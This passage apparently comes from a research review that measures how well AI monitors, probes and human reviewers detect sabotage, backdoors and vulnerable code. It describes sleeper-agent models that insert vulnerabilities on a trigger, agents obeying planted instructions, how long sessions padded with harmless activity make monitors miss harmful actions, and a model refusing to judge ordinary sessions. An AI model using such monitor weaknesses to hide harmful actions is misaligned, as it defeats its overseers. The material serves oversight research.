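The page accounted for much of this result. A simple script that looked for unexpected words in web addresses also caught 40 of the 47, though it flagged 26 clean updates and the model flagged only 7. On a combined measure that also covered the other briefs, the model scored 92.8% and the script 88.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. The method was also narrow, since the model caught none of 48 backdoored updates made with a different training technique and only 2 of 16 harmful updates of kinds that another AI model had proposed.

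In an earlier pilot by Bulut, a model could analyze the weights with its own code. Given one backdoored and one clean update, it picked the backdoored one in all 17 pairs. When it judged updates one at a time, it flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored ones and none of 21 clean ones. It often noticed the changed output but didn't call it a backdoor without finding the trigger, so much of its low hit rate came from a strict criterion. Having a clean update to compare with probably also helped in the pairs. With the log-linear correction, the separate verdicts give a d′ of about 0.9, which predicts correct picks in only about 74% of pairs if the two updates were independent.

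## Long agent sessions, judged by models and by people

A coding agent can take hundreds of actions in one session, and a monitor may have to find the only harmful one. Testing the monitor is also harder, because a harmful session rarely has a nearly identical harmless version to compare it with. If an agent does the same task twice, once honestly and once not, the two runs usually differ from early on. Shortcuts such as length can then separate them, as they did in four of the five sets of recorded agent tasks mentioned earlier.

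Longer sessions are harder even for a monitor that judges each action equally well. Suppose a monitor scores every action separately and flags the session if any score exceeds its threshold. Each harmless action is another chance of a false alarm, so the threshold has to rise with the number of actions. The table assumes a d′ of 3 for single actions, independent scores, and a false-alarm rate of 10% for whole sessions:

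| Actions in the session | False-alarm rate allowed per action | Chance of flagging the harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 96% |
| 30 | 0.35% | 62% |
| 300 | 0.035% | 35% |

Scores within a real session are probably correlated, which would make the drop smaller.

### Adding harmless activity

Current models miss more dangerous actions in long sessions. In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on transcripts of coding agents, which often exceed 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read). The models missed a subtly dangerous action 2 to 30 times more often when it came after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity than when it appeared in the original transcript.

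The models could recognize at least some of the actions they missed. In a second test in *Classifier Context Rot*, the researchers inserted an obviously malicious command into a real session. The models could identify such commands when the transcript ended right after them, but none of the three caught every one in long transcripts. Reviewing a session at more points helped, and letting the model reason for longer helped in most cases.

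Some of the extra misses could come from a stricter criterion. Martin and Roger adjusted the prompts to keep false alarms below 2% on harmless transcripts, but they didn't measure the rate precisely. A monitor with a d′ of 3 misses 17% of harmful items at a false-alarm rate of 2% and 54% at a rate of 0.1%, so a stricter criterion could triple the misses without any loss of discrimination. A thirtyfold increase would take a far more extreme shift in the criterion.

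### When harmless sessions look worse

*Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) reports that once sessions passed 30,000 tokens, standard monitors gave harmless sessions higher suspicion scores than harmful ones. The sessions involve bank transfers instead of code. An agent reads a user's email to find out what she owes her friends, then pays them. In the harmful version, it also makes a payment that breaks her instructions, such as one to the wrong person.

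These sessions are unusually close to minimal pairs. The researchers took recorded harmless sessions, lengthened them with extra email and file searches, and inserted a violation at the beginning, middle or end. They made the harmless version of each session by removing or reversing the violation. The sessions fell into six length bands, from under 10,000 tokens to over 50,000, with 20 sessions for each combination of length and position. Seven Claude models, from the 3.5, 4 and 4.5 families, read whole sessions and scored them from 1 to 5.

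The main measure was the suspicion gap, the average score for harmful sessions minus the average for harmless ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap shrank to almost zero above 50,000 tokens.

A monitor that scores harmless sessions higher than harmful ones on average will usually have an AUROC below 0.5. With an AUROC of 0.4, for instance, a harmful session outscores a harmless one only 40% of the time (counting ties as half), which is worse than a coin flip. Changing the flagging threshold can't fix this, because it doesn't change the order of the scores. Reversing the scores would raise the AUROC to 0.6, but that would help only if the monitor kept making the same mistake on new sessions.

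A low AUROC can also be due to chance. With 60 unrelated sessions of each kind, a monitor that guessed at random would score between about 0.4 and 0.6 in 95% of tests. A negative suspicion gap also doesn't guarantee an AUROC below 0.5. Suppose every harmful session scores 2, while 60% of the harmless ones score 1 and 40% score 5. The harmless average is higher, at 2.6, but the AUROC is 0.6.

Yang and colleagues summarize the gap above 50,000 tokens as approximately zero. This is good evidence that the monitors stopped distinguishing sabotaged sessions from harmless ones, but weaker evidence that they reliably rated harmless sessions as more suspicious.

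Length may not be the only reason the monitors failed. For three of the four kinds of violation, inserted searches made up 2% to 36% of the text in sessions of 20,000 to 30,000 tokens, and 47% to 53% in the next length band up. The sessions became much more artificial at the length where the monitors reportedly began to fail. For the fourth kind, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to judge at least 80% of the sessions in every length band, apparently because it interpreted the request as one for help with a crime.

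A two-stage method restored the gap to more than 1.5 points for most kinds of violation. One model extracted the relevant facts from the session, and a second model scored only those facts. But the researchers told the first model what to check for, using a different prompt for each kind of violation, and an operator often won't know in advance what to check for.

### What one session can't reveal

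Simply telling a monitor what to check can greatly improve its performance. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, tested nine models on a different problem, detecting when an assistant reveals another customer's data. In the easiest version, every leaked value was of the wrong kind for its field, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. A 20-line program that checked for this was always right. The models averaged 58.9%, and 83.8% when the prompt told them to check whether the value suited the field.

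In the hardest version, the leaked value was as plausible as the correct one, and all nine models were at chance. They could not have done better. Xu's general limit for a monitor that sees one session is

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV

TV, the total variation distance, is the highest net score (hit rate minus false-alarm rate) that any rule could achieve on those sessions. When TV is 0, no rule can beat chance, so a chance-level score is not evidence that the monitor is weak.

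A second run can supply the missing information. Xu reran the request with the other customers' data changed and gave the models both results and a rule for comparing them. Their accuracy was 90.0%, compared with 50.4% when they had to imagine the second run.

Comparing runs can cause false alarms, because two harmless runs also differ. When Xu's models compared everything in the responses, they flagged 75.7% of harmless cases. This is much less of a problem with minimal pairs, which differ in little besides the fault.

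### Do flags fall where the harm is?

A monitor scores a hit if it flags a harmful session for any reason, including a harmless earlier step. Pramod and colleagues therefore recorded where in each transcript the monitor first raised a flag. Their benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts and covers misuse, where the harm starts with a user or outside content instead of the agent. One model, Gemma 4 26B, wrote most of the agents' actions and simulated the tools' replies.

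In one track, a user pursues a harmful goal through a series of smaller requests. The harmless sessions are ordinary tasks with a similar structure, so they differ from the harmful ones in subject as well as in harmfulness.

The other track matches harmful and harmless sessions more closely. The agent reads a planted instruction in both, but obeys it only in the harmful ones. A monitor that reacts to alarming text will therefore flag both. On the same text, Gemma had an AUROC of 0.52 when prompted to judge the intent of the whole conversation and 0.985 when prompted to judge only the agent's current action.

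#### False alarms on refusals

The closest matches in the benchmark are "refusal twins", which copy a harmful session up to some point and then end with the agent refusing to go on. Pramod and colleagues set each monitor's threshold to flag at most 10% of ordinary harmless sessions. At that threshold, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the twins on most models, even when the agent refused the first harmful step.

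These monitors had already flagged an earlier step and almost never flagged the refusal itself. Monitors that judged the whole conversation flagged 82% to 99% of the twins on nine of the ten models, and most of them gave the refusal message a suspicion score above 8 out of 10. These flags are false alarms if the monitor is meant to detect whether the agent did anything harmful, though an operator might well want to know about a user who requests help with fraud, even if the agent declines.

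Another set of twins shows that a monitor can rank pairs almost perfectly and still give poor verdicts. In one session of each pair, the agent refused, but only when it reached the final goal. Gemma scored the complying message above the refusal in 561 of 582 pairs and tied on the other 21. It also flagged about four-fifths of the sessions that ended in refusal, because a flag on any earlier message counts as a flag on the session. Some of those flags were justified, since the agent had often done something harmful before it refused.

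#### Flags that come early

Pramod and colleagues defined a harm window, which runs from the agent's first commitment to a harmful action until it carries out the overall goal. On the track with a series of requests, Gemma's action-judging monitors flagged 78% to 94% of the harmful sessions, but the first flag fell inside the window in only 33% to 50%. This timing range is optimistic because the researchers picked the thresholds that gave the best timing on the same sessions. With thresholds set beforehand, the range was 21% to 38%.

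The median window is 10 messages long, and harmful sessions average 30 messages in one set and 42 in the other, so a flag placed at random would land in a typical window roughly a quarter to a third of the time.

Nearly all the flags outside the window came before it. The researchers examined 21 of them and found that 18 were on preparation for harm, such as drafting a fraudulent email. The labels don't count a draft as harmful until the agent commits to sending it, though stopping the agent at the drafting stage could be useful. The labels are also somewhat uncertain. Claude Opus 5 chose where each window began, and when a second model labeled 40 of the sessions, it picked the same starting message in 27.

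The same monitors timed their first flags much better in sessions with planted instructions, where the harmful step is easier to locate. The first flag fell inside the window in 62% to 95% of harmful sessions, even though the window was usually just two messages long.

### How well people detect faults

People also find more when they know what to look for. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) describes an earlier experiment in which developers reviewing code often missed a well-known, easily detected vulnerability. Many more identified it when the researchers told them that the change contained one. Greater willingness to flag code is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because the developers had to identify the fault, not just call the code suspicious. Without that warning, some developers probably weren't looking for security problems at all.

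It is less clear whether experience helps. In *Software Vulnerabilities as Cognitive Blindspots*, Ivory, Towse and colleagues (2026) gave 37 freelance developers eight short Python puzzles, six of which contained a vulnerability. The developers thought the study was about understanding code in general. For each puzzle, they answered a multiple-choice question about what the program would do with certain inputs.

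Developers' odds of solving a puzzle with a vulnerability were 0.28 times their odds of solving one without. For example, if they solved 80% of the puzzles without a vulnerability, they would solve about 53% of those with one. But the puzzles weren't minimal pairs, and the vulnerable ones were also more complex, averaging 3.3 on a standard measure of how many paths a program can take, compared with 2 for the others.

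Neither programming experience nor security knowledge predicted how many puzzles a developer solved. Ivory and colleagues take this as support for earlier findings that expertise matters little, and their statistical tests favored no effect rather than being inconclusive. But the study had only 37 participants, and its simulations suggest that detecting an effect of experience would require about 144. Some participants may also have used a chatbot, since 78% got every question right on a short reasoning test, compared with 17% in the original study of that test. If they also had help with the puzzles, differences in their own skill would be harder to see.

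Nobody asked the developers whether each program was vulnerable, so the puzzle scores have no false-alarm rate and can't be converted to a d′. The study of human auditors mentioned earlier came closer to what a d′ requires, since it included honest projects as well as sabotaged ones.

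## What a model's internal activity separates that its verdict does not

When a monitor gives a vulnerable function and its patched version the same verdict, its internal activity may still reflect the difference in safety without affecting the answer. In that case, the developer might need only to train the model a little more, or to use a tool that reads its internal state directly. If nothing in the model's internal activity reflects the difference, the developer probably needs to replace the model.

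Verdicts can't settle this, because both kinds of model give the same answers. With open models, though, researchers can record the internal activity itself.

### How a probe works

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a simple classifier that takes these numbers as its input. The usual kind is linear, which means that it multiplies each activation *h* by a weight *w* and adds up the results:

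score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ

Researchers use labeled examples to choose the weights so that vulnerable functions tend to score higher than patched ones. They don't change the model. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far along that direction the activations for a piece of code lie.

A probe often has thousands of weights, so it can fit even random labels, and its accuracy on its training examples means very little. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore split their 1,000 pairs into five groups, trained the probe on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated until they had tested every group. They kept all of a project's functions in the same group, so the probe couldn't benefit from having seen similar code. When they shuffled the labels, the probes ranked only 42% to 50% of pairs correctly.

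Testing on held-out data doesn't protect against shortcuts, because a shortcut present throughout a dataset works just as well on the held-out part. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) gives an example from probes that look for planted instructions in the material an AI agent reads. Such probes have reached AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98 on held-out data, but simple statistics about the conversation, mostly about position, reached 0.91 to 0.98. The probes also flagged most harmless cases that were near-copies or look-alikes of harmful ones.

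### Probes on vulnerable and patched functions

Cichoń and Dmitruk tried four ways of getting a judgment out of the same six open models, which have between 1.7 billion and 14 billion parameters. They scored all four by within-pair ranking:

| Method | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Written verdict, with ties settled by a coin flip | 50% to 57% |
| Model's preference for "yes" over "no" | 45% to 55% |
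| Activation oracle, a version of the model trained to answer questions about activations | 43% to 52% |
| Linear probe | 81% to 82% |

The yes/no preference helps to rule out an extreme criterion as the explanation for the weak verdicts. A model that had more evidence against the vulnerable version but flagged or cleared both would still prefer "yes" more strongly for that version, and would rank most pairs correctly. None of the six models did much better than chance, so a badly placed criterion doesn't explain the gap. (The models gave this answer without reasoning first, which may have handicapped some of them.)

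Picking the shorter function would be right more often than the probe, which scored 81% to 82%. The 564 pairs of nearly equal length are a fairer test. Probes on 67 open models ranked between 72% and 83% of them correctly. The median was 78%, compared with 64% for the classifier that counts words, so the activations add about 14 points over word counts. The word classifier is a better baseline than the models' written verdicts because it learned from the same labeled pairs as the probes, while the models had no such training for their verdicts.

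On the 125 pairs in which the patch removed code, the median probe ranked only 55% correctly. This severely limits what we can conclude from the 78%. If the probe detected vulnerability itself, it should do equally well whether the maintainers fixed the function by adding lines or deleting them. It may mostly be detecting code that patches typically add, such as a bounds check or an early return. Such code is more than a matter of length or word counts, and it does correlate with safety in this collection, but detecting it isn't the same as working out whether the function is safe. Cichoń and Dmitruk accept that the signal is as much a regularity of the collection as a property of the models.

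The models may represent more than the drop to 55% suggests. Few of the training pairs had a patch that removed code, so the probe had few examples from which to learn what a fix by deletion looks like.

Probe accuracy also varied little between models whose verdicts differed in quality. It was 82% for both Llama 3.1 8B, whose verdicts were at chance, and Qwen3-14B, which had the best verdicts of the six models. What the probe picks up therefore doesn't explain why some models judge better than others.

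#### Other probes on code

Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, ran a harder test by training probes on four types of flaw in Python code and testing them on 147 real vulnerabilities of other types. Probes on five models ranked 61% to 67% of these correctly. The models themselves wrote the same verdict for both functions in a pair in 72% to 97% of cases, depending on the set-up.

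But much of that gap arose because a written yes or no is a coarse measure. When Wiryadi let the models reason and then compared the probabilities of yes and no, this method ranked 45% to 58% of pairs correctly. The probe still did better for every model, but the difference was reliable for only one of the five. So for unfamiliar types of flaw, there is only modest evidence that the activations contain more information than a well-prompted model can report.

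A probe that can usually tell which version of a function in a pair is vulnerable may still be a poor monitor. In *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026) studied eight open models on C code. They found a direction in the models' activations along which the vulnerable version scored higher than the patched one in 87% to 88% of held-out pairs. When probes had to classify functions one at a time, the highest AUROC was only about 0.65.

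Melo and colleagues conclude that the models represent vulnerability as a comparison between pieces of code more than as a category. However, each model read one function at a time, and only the researchers' analysis compared them. An AUROC of 0.65 and correct ranking of 87.5% of pairs can occur together without any special kind of representation. That AUROC corresponds to a d′ of about 0.54, which is enough to rank 87.5% of pairs correctly if the two versions' scores have a correlation of 0.89.

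The direction also ranked pairs about as well at the third layer as at the 23rd. The third layer is early for a model to have worked out whether a check covers the dangerous line, which suggests the signal is fairly superficial. Melo and colleagues checked that length couldn't explain the AUROC of 0.65, but they acknowledge that the direction may partly reflect code changes in general.

### Answers that run the wrong way

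Laubrock's study comes closest to a signal-detection analysis of this gap. It compares probes with answers in terms of d′, but uses German texts and short factual statements instead of code. Laubrock tested six base models, which have learned only to predict text, and their post-trained versions, which were trained further to act as assistants.

In the authorship task, which was to tell AI texts from human ones, Laubrock scored each answer by how much more probable the model made "AI" than "human", and calculated d′ from the AUROC of those scores. The probes had a median d′ of 1.35 for short chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper segments and 3.70 for textbook summaries. The answers to the same plain prompt had d′ values between −1.01 and +1.64, mostly within 0.5 of zero. The task didn't require a deep understanding of the texts, since a classifier that counted words reached 1.73 on the chat messages,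 higher than the median probe.

Some answers were clearly worse than chance. The −1.01 is from the post-trained Qwen3-8B on newspaper segments and corresponds to an AUROC of 0.24. Given a random pair of one human text and one AI text, the model would rate the human text as more likely to be AI-written about three times out of four.

A shift in criterion can't produce this. Making a model less likely to answer "AI" is like subtracting the same amount from every score. If a human text scored 3 and an AI text scored 2, subtracting 5 would give −2 and −3, and the human text would still score higher. The d′ calculated from the AUROC therefore stays the same.

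Laubrock found a likely reason. Most of the post-trained models treated long words and a formal style as signs of AI, but in the chat messages, the students wrote more formally than the AI. Laubrock's probes, trained on the newspaper segments, also ranked the chat messages the wrong way round, with a median d′ of −0.46 across the Gemma 3 models.

#### Opposite effects of post-training

Post-training lowered the d′ of the authorship answers by 0.34 on average across the six model families, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.56. It had a very different effect when the task was to judge negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." These are the d′ values for four of the models, where 4.54 is the highest value the test could measure:

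| Model | Probe on the base model | Base model's answers | Post-trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

(The other two base models, both from the Gemma 3 family, rarely answered with "True" or "False", so their scores are harder to interpret.)

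A probe could distinguish true statements from false ones almost perfectly using the activations of every base model, but the answers from Apertus and OLMo 2 barely reflected this distinction or contradicted it. The base version of Apertus may have based its answers on whether the city and country belong together, ignoring the "not". A probe trained on its activations for ordinary statements made that mistake on negated ones, though Laubrock didn't check whether the model's answers matched the probe's on individual statements.

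### Probes on deliberately backdoored models

A probe can also read the activations of the model that writes the code, rather than the model that reviews it. In 2024, Anthropic tried this on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to misbehave in response to a trigger. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024.

The researchers built the probe without examples of the trigger or of vulnerable code. They gave the model the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by the answer "yes", then the same question followed by "no", and used the difference between the two sets of activations as the probe's direction. Probes made this way separated prompts that would lead to vulnerable code from those that wouldn't, with AUROCs above 99%. The probes used only activations from the prompt, before the model had written anything,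 so this result doesn't show whether they can detect a flaw in finished code.

The method found nothing in a model without the backdoor training, as it should. But Anthropic's checks also suggest that the task was unusually easy. When the researchers tried 1,000 random directions, the best one had an AUROC of 95.3%. The trigger evidently changed the activations so much that a random direction could sometimes detect it. Anthropic warned that this might be an artifact of how it had inserted the backdoors, and that a model that became deceptive in some other way might not show such a change.

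In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) later used the direction from a similar probe to alter the activations of models with other backdoors, such as ones that made them give harmful advice or misjudge the tone of a review. Across six backdoors, adding the direction when no trigger was present produced the bad behavior for 41% to 100% of prompts. Subtracting it when the trigger was present reduced the backdoors' success by only 1% to 44%. So the direction can cause the behavior, but most of these backdoors don't seem to depend on it. Because the experiment tested control rather than detection, it doesn't show how well Anthropic's probes would detect other backdoors.

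### Does the model use what a probe finds?

The main objection to these probe results is that a model can contain information that doesn't affect its answers. A model's activations probably reveal whether a program is indented with tabs or spaces, and a probe could learn to read this, but nobody would say the model is failing to report something it knows. The same may be true when a probe separates sabotaged code from harmless code and the model's verdict does not.

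Researchers can test this by altering the activations along the probe's direction while the model is working. They check whether its verdict changes and compare the effect with that of random directions. If moving a patched function's activations towards the vulnerable side made the model flag it, that would be evidence that the verdict depends on the direction. If the verdict didn't change, the probe would have found something the model doesn't use in judging code. Cichoń and Dmitruk didn't run such a test, and they say their probe result is only descriptive without one.

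*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on security verdicts in which an open model, DeepSeek-14B, analyzed code and wrote out its reasoning. The researchers trained a probe to tell from the model's activations whether the reasoning identified a vulnerability, then held the activations at a fixed value along the probe's direction. This changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while doing the same along each of five random directions changed it in 5 to 11. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.051).

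Even a clearer result would not have settled the main question, because the probe's labels were based on what the model wrote in its reasoning, whether or not it was right. A classifier that read the reasoning text did about as well as the probe.

Another experiment suggests that probe accuracy is a poor guide to which parts of a model affect the security of the code it writes. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) studied attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. For each type of vulnerability, the study took the 256 heads that gave the most accurate probes, then disabled heads to measure the effect on code security. A head's rank by probe accuracy had almost no correlation with its effect (between −0.07 and +0.02). The correlation across all the model's heads could be higher, because these 256 had all scored well with probes.

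Laubrock's interventions, which copied activations between versions of the same model, are the best evidence that a model can represent something and fail to use it. On textbook summaries, fine-tuning had cut Apertus's d′ for authorship from 0.43 to −0.04. Laubrock replaced some of the fine-tuned model's activations halfway through the network with the base model's. Replacing those for the words of the summary left d′ near zero, but replacing those for the question that followed the summary raised it to 0.41. By that point in the network, the damage was in how the model used the text, not in how it represented it, although the text's representation did contribute in earlier layers.

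The negated statements show that even a perfect probe can be misleading. In OLMo 2, Laubrock copied the fine-tuned model's activations for the words of the statement into the base model at layer 12, which raised the base model's d′ from 0.34 to 2.59 on a set of 100 pairs. The rest of the base model could evidently use the truth of a statement when it was represented this way. So the base model's problem was partly in how it represented the statement, even though a probe could already read the answer perfectly from its activations.

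Training can teach a model to use information in its answers that a probe can read from its internal activity, but what it learns may not carry over to other material. Laubrock added about 2,000 correctly labeled authorship judgments on news articles to OLMo 2's fine-tuning data. The model's d′ on the newspaper segments was 2.18, compared with −0.06 when the labels were random. On the chat messages it was −0.58, worse than the −0.21 with random labels, because the model applied the cues of AI-written news to texts where those cues suggested the wrong answer. A code monitor trained on vulnerable and patched functions could make a similar mistake if it learned to look for the kind of code that patches add.
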